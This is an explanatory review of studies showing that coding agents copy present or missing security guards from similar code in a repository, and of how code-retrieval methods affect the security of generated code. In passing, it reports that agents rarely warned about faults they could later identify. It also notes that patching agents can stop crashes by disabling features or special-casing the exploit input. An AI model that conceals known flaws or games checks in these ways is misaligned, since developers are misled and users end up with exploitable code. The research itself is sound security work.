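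An effect as large as the one in Pearce and colleagues' experiment would show even with a poor judge. With the same example values for *s* and *f*, their 94-point gap would still appear as 38 points. Something else must differ between the two studies, and the most obvious candidate is the task. Pearce and colleagues added a database function next to another database function, so the model could reuse the same kind of query. Wu and colleagues' main prompt ruled out this kind of similarity. For example, a patch that checks a length field in a network packet gives little guidance to a model writing a function for a problem in another domain.

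Wu and colleagues' other prompts make this explanation less convincing. In one, they asked for a similar function with the same implementation patterns. In another, they told the model to use exactly the same techniques, including the same approach to error handling "(or lack thereof)" and the same input validation. They report consistent results across all the prompts but give no separate figures for each.

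A model that followed the prompt demanding exact imitation should have omitted a check more often after seeing the vulnerable version. If the measured rate really didn't change, either the models did not copy the flaw or the measurement could not detect it when they did. Checking a few functions by hand would have helped to show which.

The examples also differed in how clearly they showed the safeguard. In a short database function, the query makes up most of the code and is either safe or unsafe. A BigVul patch may change one line of a long function and leave several other unchecked operations in place. The patched and unpatched examples are then nearly identical, and the patched one may not look any safer.

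Newer models could also be less affected by bad examples, but this can't be the whole explanation. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, which tested security with exploits instead of a judge, found that even newer models working as coding agents wrote less secure C and C++ code when similar code in the repository was insecure.

The most likely explanation is that the task was only distantly related to the examples, the examples differed only slightly from each other, and the judge was noisy. The imitation prompts leave some doubt about this, which only a rerun with exploits or another reliable test would remove.

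Wu and colleagues also conclude that secure examples do not help, but their experiment could not show this because no model wrote code without an example. Every prompt contained either a patched or a vulnerable function, and the 45% rate that they call a baseline comes from the prompts with a patched function.

### Whether the example has to be similar

Experiments that compare different kinds of context suggest that an example's similarity to the code being written matters more than its mere presence. Pearce and colleagues tested a prompt in which the database password had been moved out of the code. This good security practice was in the same file as the function that Copilot had to write, but it concerns passwords, not queries, and it did not prevent SQL injection. Of 25 programs, 8 were vulnerable, against 6 in the control. With one secure database function in the same place, none were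 vulnerable.

Zhong and Wang's unrelated examples were also correct, but they did not reduce misuse. GPT-3.5's misuse rate rose from 63% with no example to 68% with an unrelated one, and GPT-4's rose from 69% to 70%. Misuse fell only when the example used the same library function as the question.

Insecure examples seem to follow the same pattern. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* found that insecure neighbouring applications made little difference when their types of weakness could not occur in the new program. A file full of insecure code therefore does not necessarily make every function that a model adds to it less secure.

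In these studies, however, "similar" mostly means that the example and the new code contain the same risky operation. Zhong and Wang's related examples performed a different task from the question and shared only the library function with it. This suggests that any neighbouring function that tests the result of `malloc` might help the model include that test in `copy_label`, even if the function has nothing to do with labels. A neighbour that does the same job, such as `copy_name`, would also show how to check the item and the length of its text. None of these experiments measured how much more this closer match would help.

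The early studies varied either the security of the examples or their similarity to the task, but not both. Pearce and colleagues compared secure and vulnerable examples, all related to the task, while Zhong and Wang compared related and unrelated examples, all correct. A full test would include secure and vulnerable examples of both related and unrelated code.

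## When similar code has or lacks the guard: paired tests with coding agents

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment much like the one proposed for `copy_label`. In *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, Chenhao Sun, Niels Mündler-Sasahara, Mark Vero and Martin Vechev of ETH Zurich gave coding agents the same task several times, changing only the security of other code in the repository. Half of the study uses real C and C++ projects, where the similar code either has the guard or lacks it. The other half uses small web applications and adds two conditions, one with no neighbouring code and one with neighbouring code whose weaknesses could not occur in the new program.

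Sun and colleagues tested five models released between July and September 2026. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GLM 5.3 ran in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent software, and GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra ran in OpenAI's Codex. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra did only the C and C++ tasks.

### The context-security gap

Each generated program *y* gets a functional check, pass(*y*), and one security test for each type of weakness that the task could introduce, sec₁(*y*), …, secₖ(*y*). Each result is 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. The secure pass rate in a context *C* is

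S(*C*) = the average, over all tasks and samples, of pass(*y*) × sec₁(*y*) × … × secₖ(*y*).

A program's test results are multiplied together, so it counts only if it passes every test. If an agent writes `copy_label` five times, four versions build, and three of those withstand the exploit, its secure pass rate on that task is 60%.

Let *R*⁺ be the repository with secure similar code, *R*⁻ the same repository with insecure similar code, and *R*⁰ a version with no similar code. The *context-security gap* is S(*R*⁺) − S(*R*⁻), and it has two parts:

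S(*R*⁺) − S(*R*⁻) = [S(*R*⁺) − S(*R*⁰)] + [S(*R*⁰) − S(*R*⁻)].

The benefit of secure examples is S(*R*⁺) − S(*R*⁰), and the harm from insecure ones is S(*R*⁰) − S(*R*⁻). The web tasks measure both. The C and C++ tasks measure only their sum, S(*R*⁺) − S(*R*⁻), because functions taken from real projects depend on the code around them, so there is no clean way to remove all the similar code.

### Functions cut out of five C and C++ projects

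The C and C++ tasks come from *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 1,507 past memory faults in 188 open-source projects. The faults are taken from OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds programs large numbers of random inputs and records the ones that crash them. Each entry has the code from before the fix, the fix, and a proof-of-concept exploit, which is an input that crashes the old version but not the fixed one.

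Sun and colleagues kept the 804 faults whose fix changed a single function. A text-matching search found similar code elsewhere in the repository for 253 of them. They reviewed about 50 of these by hand and ended up with 20 tasks: six from FFmpeg (audio and video), five each from Ghostscript (PostScript and PDF) and OpenSC (smart cards), and two each from c-blosc2 (compression) and libxml2 (XML).

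For each task, they replaced a stretch of code that included everything the fix had changed with a placeholder. They then wrote a short description of what the missing code should do, without mentioning the safety requirement. They also made sure the repository contained enough information for an agent to write the code safely.

To make the two contexts, they judged whether each similar place in the repository followed the secure or the insecure pattern. If most were insecure, they used the original repository as the insecure context and added the guards to make the secure one. If most were secure, they did the reverse. One context in each pair is therefore close to the developers' own code, and it may include a few examples of the opposite pattern.

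Each agent attempted each task five times in each context, for 100 implementations per context. The prompt did not tell the agents to look at similar code. An implementation counted as a success if the project built and the exploit did not crash it.

### The path-length check in OpenSC

One of the OpenSC tasks shows how the copying happens. OpenSC stores the path of a file on a smart card in a structure with a 16-byte array, `value`, and a field, `len`, for the number of bytes in use. OpenSC's *sc_path_t* reference page and its Rust counterpart, Docs.rs' *Type Alias sc_path_t*, both give this layout.

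The missing code belonged to the function `setcos_new_file` in `pkcs15-setcos.c`. According to the description, the code should take the path of the parent directory and append the new file's two-byte ID. If a file with that path already exists, it should add one to the ID and try again. The description did not specify what to do if the path was too long.

Another file, `pkcs15-myeid.c`, does the same job for a different type of card. In simplified form, its secure version looks like this:

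```c
if (p->len >= SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE - 2)   /* the guard */
    return SC_ERROR_INTERNAL;
/* append the two bytes of the ID */
p->value[p->len++] = id / 256;
p->value[p->len++] = id % 256;
```

`SC_MAX_PATH_SIZE` is 16. Without the guard, if a parent path already fills all 16 bytes, the next write goes to `value[16]`, past the end of the array. The `len` field comes immediately after the array, so this write can corrupt the length that the following write relies on.

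Sun and colleagues print the full transcripts of two runs by GPT-5.6 Sol. In both, the agent read the unfinished function, searched for related ones, and opened `pkcs15-myeid.c`. When that file lacked the guard, the agent said it contained "the same path-allocation pattern" and wrote the code without a guard. The project built, but the exploit crashed it. When the file had the guard, the agent said it was "applying that block verbatim" and included the guard in its code, and the exploit did not cause a crash.

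The model's guard has the same log message and error code as the one in `pkcs15-myeid.c`. Both guards are also slightly too strict, rejecting a 14-byte path even though two more bytes would just fit. These details suggest that the model copied the guard. It could also have remembered them from the real OpenSC code, but memory alone would not explain why the check was missing from the other run.

In the run without the guard, the agent also searched the project's version history for an earlier copy of the function, but found only the version with the placeholder. Keeping other versions out of the history was necessary because an agent can copy from them. *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a Northwestern University study in which an agent with access to a project's full history found an earlier related fix and reproduced it almost line for line.

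### Secure pass rates with and without the guard

All five agents had lower secure pass rates when the similar code was insecure. The gap ranged from 25 to 49 percentage points and averaged 35.4. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest gap, with 91 of 100 implementations passing when the similar code was secure and 42 of 100 when it was insecure.

Twenty tasks is a small sample, and several attempts at one task tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose, pessimistically, that each task either flipped completely from success to failure or did not change at all. The standard error of a gap *g* would then be about

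√(*g* × (1 − *g*) / 20),

which is 11 points for a gap of 49 and 10 points for a gap of 25. Even the smallest gap would be about two and a half standard errors from zero. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though the true averages could differ from these by several points.

The sample is also less varied than its size suggests, because at least two of the 20 tasks concern the length of the same kind of path in the same file. Jelen (2023), in *File opensc-CVE-2023-40661-8of10.patch of Package opensc.33736*, shows the real fix for another of the five OpenSC faults, a four-line check, also in `pkcs15-setcos.c`, that rejects a path shorter than two bytes.

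The results apply to functions that resemble others in the same repository, and such functions may be a minority. If the other candidates had passed manual review at the same rate as the 50 the researchers checked, about 100 of the 804 faults, or one in eight, would have qualified. When a repository has no code similar to the function being written, the security of the rest of the project might matter much less.

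Without a neutral condition, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from secure examples helping and how much from insecure examples hurting. If GPT-5.6 Sol would score 90% with no similar code in view, the insecure examples caused nearly all of the gap, whereas a score of 45% would mean the secure examples did. The C and C++ results therefore fit Lin and colleagues' 2024 remark that good examples make code safer, but do not quite confirm it.

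### What a successful build leaves unchecked

The functional check in this half of the study is weak. Sun and colleagues count C or C++ code as working if the project builds, because their descriptions do not fully specify what the missing code should do. A version of `setcos_new_file` that always returned an error would build, and the exploit would fail against it. *SecRepoBench* (2025), a benchmark that also cuts code out of real C and C++ projects, uses the developers' unit tests as well as an exploit.

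Research on patching, in which agents try to fix a known vulnerability in existing code, suggests how much a stricter check could matter. *PatchBench* (2026) tested 11 agents on 213 patching tasks. On average, 83.1% of the patches stopped the original crash, but the agents solved 45.3% of the tasks once the patches also had to pass further security and functional checks. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, one of the agents in the ETH study, stopped over 97% of the crashes and solved 59.2% of the tasks.

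The Northwestern study, *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), found the same problem. According to Pogorelec, a third of Claude Opus 4.7's patches that stopped a crash failed the tests the project's maintainers wrote for the real fix. The study itself lists several ways to stop a crash without properly fixing the bug, such as disabling the feature or adding a special case for the input that triggers it.

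An agent trying to fix a crash has more reason to take such shortcuts than the agents in the ETH study, which did not know which fault the researchers would test for. Still, GPT-5.6 Sol's 91% probably overstates how often its code was both safe and correct. The gap between contexts is more reliable, because the same lenient check applied to both. It would be misleading only if one context led to more broken code than the other.

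The exploit is a single input, so it could also miss the same mistake in a different form. Where possible, Sun and colleagues put the vulnerable operation at the start of the missing section, so that little of the agent's own code would run before it.

### Code that the models may have memorised

All five projects are public, so the models may have seen the missing functions in training. Sun and colleagues looked for signs of this in the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to retrieve the project's original source code in 50% of its runs, and the other agents did so in at most 3.5%. Every attempt failed because the agents had no network access.

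The agents' messages almost never mentioned remembering the original code, but 64% of GLM 5.3's reasoning traces did. The researchers could not read the other models' reasoning, which may have included similar statements. The researchers did not check whether GLM 5.3's recollections were correct, because it was unclear which version of the code they referred to.

Memorisation alone can't produce the gap, because the model and the task are the same in both contexts, but it could change the gap's size. If the model wrote the original function from memory in both contexts, the gap would be smaller. Insecure neighbours might also make a project look like an older version of itself, which would make the gap larger because the model would be more likely to recall the older, faulty function.

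### Web applications with secure, insecure or no neighbours

The web tasks give more control over what an agent can see. They come from *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which uses a language model to write programming tasks together with functional tests and exploits. It extends *BaxBench* (2025), a benchmark of 28 web application scenarios. Sun and colleagues chose 24 of the newer scenarios and set each in Python, Go, JavaScript and Rust, which gave 96 tasks.

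In each task, the agent writes a complete application from a specification. One application, TemplateForge, stores text templates and lets users import new ones from a file on the server. If the import function accepts any path, a user can read files that should be private, a weakness called *path traversal*. To test for it, the researchers place a marker file outside the permitted directory and try to make the application read it.

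The repository also contained up to five finished applications in neighbouring folders. Each could have at least one of the same types of weakness as the new application, such as path traversal or SQL injection. The agent did not need these applications for its task, and the default prompt did not mention them. The researchers prepared a secure and an insecure version of each one, and both versions passed all the functional tests.

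The checks are stronger here than in the C and C++ half. A new application had to pass functional tests and resist an exploit for every relevant type of weakness. The exploits also seem fairly reliable. *AutoBaxBuilder* reports a manual inspection of 71 of its own exploits, only one of which was unsound. It warns that tests for resource exhaustion often give false alarms, but the ETH study did not use such tests. The ETH researchers also made the attacks consistent across tasks and inspected the code whenever a modified test reported a flaw during validation.

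The table shows the percentage-point change in the secure pass rate relative to the condition without neighbours. The figures for Opus 5 with secure neighbours and GPT-5.6 Sol with insecure neighbours follow from the published averages and gaps.

| Agent | Secure neighbours | Insecure neighbours | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | +1.4 | −4.5 | 5.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +2.8 | −2.1 | 4.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +9.0 | −3.5 | 12.5 |
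| Average | +4.4 | −3.4 | 7.8 |

Each agent did each task three times per condition. By the formula given earlier, the standard error is at most √(0.5 / (3 × 96)), or about 4 points, for a single agent's change and about 2.4 points for the average. This suggests that the average gap of 7.8 points is real, but the separate estimates of benefit and harm are less certain. Both estimates also use the same runs without neighbours as their baseline. If those runs happened to go badly, the benefit would look too large and the harm too small.

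There is still good evidence that both effects exist. The changes went in the same direction for all three agents, and both effects grew when the prompt included an instruction to follow existing code. With that instruction, five neighbours also produced a larger gain or loss than one for all three agents.

Sun and colleagues infer from this that flaws could accumulate. An agent copies a flaw, its code joins the repository, and the next agent has one more bad example to follow. This is plausible, but they did not let agents build on each other's work.

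The average gap is less than a quarter of the gap for C and C++. The researchers' explanation is that an agent has to read the surrounding code to complete a function in a real project, but can write TemplateForge without opening a neighbour's files. The C and C++ tasks were also unusual in having similar code that performed nearly the same operation. A web application can fail for many reasons unrelated to its neighbours, which limits how much the neighbours can change the score. The difference between the two halves isn't good evidence that C programmers face a greater risk than web developers.

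The effect of the neighbours' security depended on the type of weakness. When the neighbours had only weaknesses that could not occur in the new application, their security had small and inconsistent effects, even though the prompt told the agents to follow existing code. When the researchers made the neighbours insecure in one way at a time, the new applications mostly had more flaws of that type, and flaws of other types changed little. The agents seem to have copied particular patterns rather than a general level of care.

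The largest increases were for poorly protected passwords and other credentials, path traversal, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker's script runs in another user's browser. SQL injection was not among them, although Copilot had copied that flaw in almost every program in Pearce and colleagues' test. One possible reason is that current models use safe database queries by default, so a bad example is less likely to change what they write.

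### Instructions to follow existing code or to be careful

Sun and colleagues repeated the tests with three additions to the prompt. One told the agent to study how the existing code was organised and match its structure and style. Another was the warning "Be careful when using existing code, and don't bring in bugs from it." The last, a general security hint from *BaxBench*, asked the agent to follow best practices and avoid common vulnerabilities.

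In the C and C++ tasks, the instruction to follow existing style widened the gap to between 39 and 55 points. The instruction covered only structure and style, but all five agents wrote less secure code in the insecure context than they had with the default prompt, leaving out more of the guards. Developers often give instructions like this to keep a project consistent, and may not expect them to affect security.

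The warning and the security hint both narrowed the gap, to between 11 and 32 points across the five agents. The hint worked better for GLM 5.3 and the two Claude models, and the warning worked better for the two GPT models. With the hint, GPT-5.6 Sol's secure pass rate rose from 91% to 100% in the secure context and from 42% to 68% in the insecure one. Part of the narrowing is a ceiling effect, since the rate in the secure context could not rise above 100%.

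These agents respond to requests for secure code much better than Copilot did in 2021, when a comment asking for a secure function didn't help. But the request doesn't cancel out the effect of a bad example. When asked for secure code, GPT-5.6 Sol never reproduced the fault if the similar code was secure, but still failed about a third of the time if it was not.

In the web tasks, the instruction to follow existing style made secure neighbours more helpful and insecure ones more harmful for all three agents. GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbours doubled from 4.5 to 9 points. Compared with that instruction, the warning reduced the harm for all three, but it also reduced the benefit of secure neighbours. It seems to have made the agents rely less on existing code in general, rather than helping them reject the bad parts. In a project with consistently good guards, such a warning could therefore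 remove some of the protection that existing code provides.

Compared with the default prompt, the warning removed the harm from insecure neighbours for Opus 5, reduced it for GLM 5.3, and made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol. The warning's wording may partly explain these mixed results. In the web tasks, it began by telling the agent where the other applications were, which the default prompt did not, so some agents may have opened insecure files that they would otherwise have ignored.

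The general hint made all three agents' applications considerably more secure when there were no neighbours. When the researchers combined it with the instruction to follow existing style, insecure neighbours still caused some harm, though less than before, and secure neighbours added little or nothing. For these common web weaknesses, a reminder and a good example may supply much of the same information.

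### Asking the agents about their own code

An agent might copy code that lacks a guard because it cannot see that anything is wrong. To test this, Sun and colleagues took C and C++ implementations that had failed the exploit in the insecure context with the default prompt, using three of the five runs for each task. In one copy of each finished conversation, they asked the agent to review its code and say whether it contained any bugs. In a separate copy, they asked why it had written the code that way.

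A review counted only if it identified the fault that the exploit had triggered. An explanation counted only if the agent explicitly said that it had followed other code, and that code had a similar fault.

| Agent | Identified the fault | Said it followed similarly faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 75.8% | 78.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64.2% | 75.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 69.7% | 75.8% |
| Average | 69.9% | 76.5% |

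The percentages imply about 30 faulty implementations per agent, so the differences between agents mean little. On average, though, a lack of knowledge explains only a minority of the faults. The averages also imply that in at least 46% of the faulty implementations, the agent could identify the fault and also said that it had followed similarly faulty code.

An agent that can find a fault when asked may still miss it while writing code. The question about bugs directs attention to safety, which the original task did not do. Sun and colleagues conclude that the agents put consistency with the project ahead of security, but the agents may not have considered security until someone asked.

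The researchers suggest adding a review step after the agent has finished. Their results make this promising, but they asked only about implementations known to be faulty. They did not measure whether the agents could correct the faults they found, or how often the agents would report the same fault in code that already had the guard. Many such false alarms would make the review much less useful.

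The agents' explanations are weaker evidence than the experiment. An agent can look back at its transcript, see which files it opened, and build a plausible explanation from them, whether or not those files determined what it wrote. Here the explanations agree with the experiment, in which changing those files changed the code.

The agents rarely mentioned the faults unless asked. Sun and colleagues had two language models check whether the final message accompanying each faulty implementation warned of the fault. Claude Opus 5.5 gave a warning in 11.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 5.9%, while GLM 5.3, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra never did. When asked a single follow-up question, GPT-6 Astra disclosed about three quarters of the faults the researchers asked about.

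## How tools choose the code a model sees, and what that does to security

Every C and C++ task in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* came from a repository that contained similar code, and the researchers had arranged for that code to be mostly guarded or mostly unguarded. Coding tools pick a few thousand tokens from a project that may contain a million, without information about whether it has similar code or whether that code is guarded. The model may therefore read a guarded function, an unguarded one, or neither.

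### Five ways to fill the context

The simplest method is to send the model the lines before and after the place where the new code belongs. When a tool completes `copy_label` this way, the model sees a `copy_name` function just above it, including any guards, but doesn't see one in another file.

*Similarity search* covers the whole repository. The tool cuts the code into pieces, scores each piece against a query, and adds the highest-scoring pieces to the prompt until it reaches a limit. The query may be the programmer's request or the code near the gap. Some searches match words. Others compare *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. In an example from Cursor, which makes a code editor, the query "where do we handle authentication?" can find a file called `middleware/session.ts`, although the word "authentication" never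 appears in it.

*Dependency extraction* fetches the definitions of names the code uses, rather than code that looks similar. For `copy_label`, it would fetch the definitions of `struct item` and `LABEL_MAX`, and perhaps the project's own allocator, which would show whether the allocator can return NULL. But it would not fetch `copy_name`, because `copy_label` doesn't call it.

In *repeated retrieval*, the model writes a draft, the tool searches again with the draft as part of the query, and the model tries again. RepoCoder, which *SEEK* (2026) lists among the main methods for retrieving code, works this way. The draft can help the tool find functions that the original request didn't mention. But if the draft lacks a guard, the second search could return more code without one, because that code resembles the draft.

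With *agent search*, the model chooses what to search for and which files to open. In *How Claude Code works in large codebases*, Anthropic prefers this to a prepared index of embeddings, because an index can be hours or weeks out of date and return a function that the team has since renamed. An outdated index could also return a version of a function from before someone added a guard. Anthropic acknowledges that agent search works best when the agent starts with enough information to know where to look.

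Developers usually judge methods for choosing code by whether they help the model answer questions or write working code. Heule, Jia and Jain at Cursor report that adding embeddings to text search made answers about a codebase 12.5% more accurate on average, and that programmers were more likely to keep the resulting changes, but neither result shows whether the code was secure.

### Why a search can return a guarded or an unguarded relative

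A common word-matching method, BM25, shows why similarity search doesn't favour safe code. It gives a piece of code *d* the score

score(*d*) = Σ IDF(*t*) × *f*(*t*, *d*) × (*k* + 1) / [*f*(*t*, *d*) + *k* × (1 − *b* + *b* × |*d*| / *L*)],

where the sum covers each word *t* in the query. IDF(*t*) is larger for rarer words, *f*(*t*, *d*) is the number of times *t* occurs in *d*, |*d*| is the length of *d*, and *L* is the average length of a piece. The constants *k* and *b* are often 1.2 and 0.75.

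A query for `copy_label` contains words such as "copy", "label" and "item". A guard mostly adds `if`, `NULL` and `return`, which don't indicate what the function does. These words add little or nothing to the sum, but they lengthen the function, which lowers its score. Suppose that each matching word occurs once and that the average piece has 60 words. An unguarded relative of 40 words then scores 1.16 × IDF(*t*) for each match and ranks above a guarded relative of 70 words, which scores 0.94 × IDF(*t*).

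The effect can also reverse when the query includes guarded code from around the gap, because similar guarded code then matches it better. A tool that cuts code into pieces of equal length removes the penalty for length. In every case, the score depends on the wording of the code, not on its safety.

An example from libjpeg-turbo, an open-source JPEG library, shows similarity search working well. The project includes `cjpeg`, a program that converts other image formats to JPEG and has a separate reader for each format. Bossen (2014), in *Check image size when reading targa file*, extended an existing test in the reader for Targa images so that it also rejects an image with no width or height. In simplified form, the addition is:

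```c
if (width == 0 || height == 0)
    ERREXIT(cinfo, JERR_TGA_BADPARMS);
```

The GIF reader lacked this check, so a GIF with zero width made the program divide by zero and crash. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2021-20205*, the flaw affected only `cjpeg`, not the library. The fix, DRC's *cjpeg* (2021), added the same check at both places where the reader takes a width and height from the file. Division by zero is not a memory fault, but the check works like a test for NULL.

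In *A.S.E 2.0*, Jiongchi Yu, Keke Lian and colleagues removed the GIF reader's code for parsing dimensions and asked GPT-5.4 to write a replacement, without mentioning that the dimensions might be zero. When the model was given any of four selections of repository code that lacked a zero check, its code passed every functional test but crashed on a zero-width GIF in every run. Another selection method, which combined word matching with embeddings, retrieved the Targa reader, which has a zero check. GPT-5.4 reproduced that check, and its code resisted the exploit in every run.

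That success depended on the Targa reader already having Bossen's guard, which the project merged in August 2015. In an older copy of the repository, the same search could have returned a Targa reader with the same flaw as the GIF reader.

In a second case, similarity search failed on a web page in the medical records system OpenEMR that let any logged-in user amend a patient's record. The most similar pages, which list and print amendments, had no permission check. The correct permission appeared only in a page about patient demographics. Yu and colleagues collected 18 attempts for each way of choosing the context. No method designed to help the model write working code produced more than three secure versions, because similarity search tended to select the unchecked pages. When the researchers supplied the relevant safeguards themselves, 12 of the 18 attempts were secure. Another four checked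 the permission too late, after processing the request.

### How CASE-Bench works

Yu and colleagues built CASE-Bench to find out how often such successes and failures occur. It has 145 tasks based on real vulnerabilities in 51 open-source projects. They started with 1,236 public records and kept the vulnerabilities they could rebuild, exploit and cut out as a single region of code. Of the tasks, 65 involve memory safety, 42 involve injection, 25 involve access control and 13 involve other weaknesses.

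Each task uses the last version of the project before the fix. An expert removed the code that the fix changes, typically about ten lines, and described its intended behaviour without naming an attack or a defence. Two experts then marked the safeguards and any insecure examples elsewhere in the repository. Because these versions predate the fix, 74 of the tasks have at least one insecure example.

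A generated program has to build, pass functional tests and resist an exploit. The functional tests include harmless inputs that take the same path through the program as the exploit, so code that rejects everything fails, which the researchers confirmed on all 145 tasks. The tests can also accept secure solutions that differ from the developers' patch. A reviewer who had not seen the patch wrote a different secure solution for each task, and 143 of these passed every check.

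Yu and colleagues compared 13 methods of choosing code. Eleven aim to help the model write working code, and together they cover all five approaches described above. The researchers reproduced these methods' selection rules in one shared system, so the results don't directly measure the original products. Every prompt contained the full target file, and each method could add at most 8,000 tokens.

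The remaining two methods aim to improve security. CodeGuarder adds security knowledge from outside the project. Source-sink, which the researchers designed, searches the project's own code. It starts from untrusted values that reach the missing code and traces where they could go next. When a path leads to a sensitive operation, such as a database write, it retrieves the code along the path and the conditions that guard it. If it finds no such path, it adds nothing.

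Six models attempted every task three times with each method and under six comparison conditions, producing 49,590 programs. The models included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are older than the agents in the ETH Zurich study.

### More working code, but little more secure code

The table shows nine of the 19 conditions. The last column, calculated from the published rates, is the share of working programs that resisted the exploit.

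| Added to the target file | Working | Working and secure | Correct but exploitable | Secure share of working code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.9% | 12.6% | 44.3% | 22% |
| Similar code (ReACC-Hybrid) | 61.9% | 15.4% | 46.5% | 25% |
| Several searches combined (ProCC-Multi) | 65.1% | 14.9% | 50.2% | 23% |
| Code chosen by Claude Code | 63.8% | 16.3% | 47.5% | 26% |
| Word-matched code (CCEval-BM25) | 60.3% | 11.5% | 48.8% | 19% |
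| About 118,000 tokens of the repository | 60.9% | 12.1% | 48.8% | 20% |
| CodeGuarder | 58.8% | 16.8% | 42.0% | 29% |
| Source-sink | 61.2% | 18.1% | 43.1% | 30% |
| Safeguards and attack path marked by experts | 62.3% | 24.8% | 37.5% | 40% |

The eleven methods aimed at working code raised the share of working programs by up to 8.2 percentage points, but they raised the secure pass rate by at most 3.7 points, and four lowered it slightly. None differed reliably from the target file alone once the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons. A small benefit is still possible, because the study was likely to detect only differences of about 5.6 points or more.

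ProCC-Multi improved correctness without much gain in security. It added 8.2 points of working code, but 5.9 of those points were exploitable. Retrieving the right helper function can make a broken program work, but the program still needs code that guards against attacks.

Measuring the share of working code that is secure removes this effect. Wu and colleagues warn that such a figure can hide a collapse in the amount of code that works, but here the working share stays between 57% and 65%. The secure share of working code barely changes with most general methods and nearly doubles with the safeguards that experts marked.

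Source-sink was the only one of the 13 methods with a statistically reliable gain. It added 5.5 points, about 45% of the 12.2 points gained with the marked safeguards. (The "4%" printed in the paper must be missing a digit.) Source-sink's advantage over a simple reminder to write secure code was not statistically reliable, although the reminder added only 1.3 points. Security-related code from an unrelated project added 0.3 points, so a general cue about security seems to explain little of the gain.

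The results also depend on the type of weakness. In this table, "best general method" means the code chosen by Claude Code, and all figures are secure pass rates.

| Weakness | Target file alone | Best general method | CodeGuarder | Source-sink | Marked safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory safety | 16.2% | 21.4% | 21.8% | 19.9% | 26.2% |
| Injection | 13.4% | 16.8% | 17.7% | 21.2% | 28.0% |
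| Access control | 2.0% | 2.9% | 3.1% | 9.3% | 17.6% |

The best general method gained about half as much as the marked safeguards did for memory safety, and almost nothing for access control. One reason is that many memory guards look similar everywhere, so a model that sees a bounds check in one function can write a similar one in another. A permission rule such as OpenEMR's is specific to the project and may appear in only one place.

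Ordinary retrieval can do even better on memory safety if someone picks the right method for each task. Yu and colleagues used two runs to find the best general method for each task and model, then scored it on the third run. The secure pass rate on memory-safety tasks was 25.6%, nearly the same as with the marked safeguards. A real tool couldn't choose methods this way because it would need the test results in advance, but the result suggests that an ordinary search can often find useful guards.

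Even with the marked safeguards in the prompt, nearly three quarters of the memory-safety attempts failed. Some didn't work, and others worked but the exploit succeeded against them.

### Adding and removing single pieces of code

To isolate the effect of a safeguard, Yu and colleagues changed one piece of context at a time, using three of the six models. Comparing the methods can't isolate this effect, because they also differ in how much code they retrieve and what else that code contains.

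They started with the safeguards and attack path that the experts had marked, then removed one kind of safeguard:

| Removed from the context | Fall in secure pass rate |
|---|---|
| Safe library or project function | 8.1 points |
| Validator, which checks input | 6.7 points |
| Policy, which defines what the program allows | 5.2 points |
| Caller contract | 3.9 points |

A caller contract is an agreement between caller and callee, like the one `copy_label` needs. Losing the caller contract did the least damage, but that damage was still larger than the gain from any of the eleven general methods.

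Removing code also shortens the prompt and moves everything that followed the code. To check whether this mattered, the researchers replaced the removed code with irrelevant code of the same length. The secure pass rate still fell by 3.6 to 7.7 points, so most of the loss came from the missing content. Between 56% and 62% of the lost secure programs became correct but exploitable. The rest stopped working properly because they needed some of the missing content to function.

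When the researchers inserted the missing safeguards into the code that Claude Code had chosen, the secure pass rate rose by 5.9 points. Removing the safeguards from the code that Source-sink had chosen cut its gain from 6.0 points to 1.2, which suggests that its benefit comes mostly from the safeguards and not from the path that leads to them.

For the 74 tasks whose repositories already contained an insecure example, the researchers inserted one such example at a random place among the marked safeguards. The share of correct but exploitable programs rose by 6.3 points, compared with 0.6 points when they inserted irrelevant code of the same length in the same place. An insecure example can therefore make the generated code less secure even when the prompt also contains the right safeguard.

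These effects are much smaller than the gaps of 25 to 49 points in the ETH Zurich study, but Yu and colleagues added only one insecure example and left the safeguards in place, whereas the ETH researchers changed most of the similar code.

### Length, position and names

More context is not always better. With ReACC-Hybrid, the secure pass rate on the same three models rose from 13.5% with the target file alone to 16.6% with up to 8,000 tokens of retrieved code, then fell to 14.6% at 32,000. Beyond 8,000 tokens, the search kept finding more of the functions that the official fix uses. It also found more insecure examples, which appeared in 41% of contexts at 8,000 tokens and 90% at 32,000. (These percentages must refer to the 74 tasks that have an insecure example, although the paper's caption says all 145.)

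The more likely cause of the decline is the extra code that a longer search adds. After finding the most closely related functions, the search keeps adding other similar ones, many of which may have the same flaw. Adding 2,000 to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant code raised the share of correct but exploitable programs by at most 0.9 points, so length alone doesn't explain the decline.

Context length matters when the safeguard is in the middle. Putting it there lowered the score by 0.6 points in a 4,000-token context and by 5.9 points in a 64,000-token context. A tool that retrieves the right safeguard can therefore lose much of the benefit by placing it in the middle of a large amount of other code.

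Models also seem to recognise some safeguards by name. When the researchers gave a safeguard a neutral name throughout the repository, the secure pass rate fell by 3.1 points overall, with a drop of 4.6 points for web tasks but only 1.2 for memory safety. Renaming a function such as `check_permission` hides its purpose, but a check such as `if (out == NULL)` works the same whatever the variable is called.

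### Safeguards that the model sees but doesn't use

To learn why working programs were still exploitable, the researchers labelled the failures by comparing the generated code with the context. The context lacked an adequate safeguard in 20.6 of every 100 programs the models wrote with the eleven general methods, and in 12.3 of every 100 with CodeGuarder and Source-sink. The rate of programs that resembled an insecure example in the context was also lower with those two methods, at 3.8 per 100 compared with 9.0.

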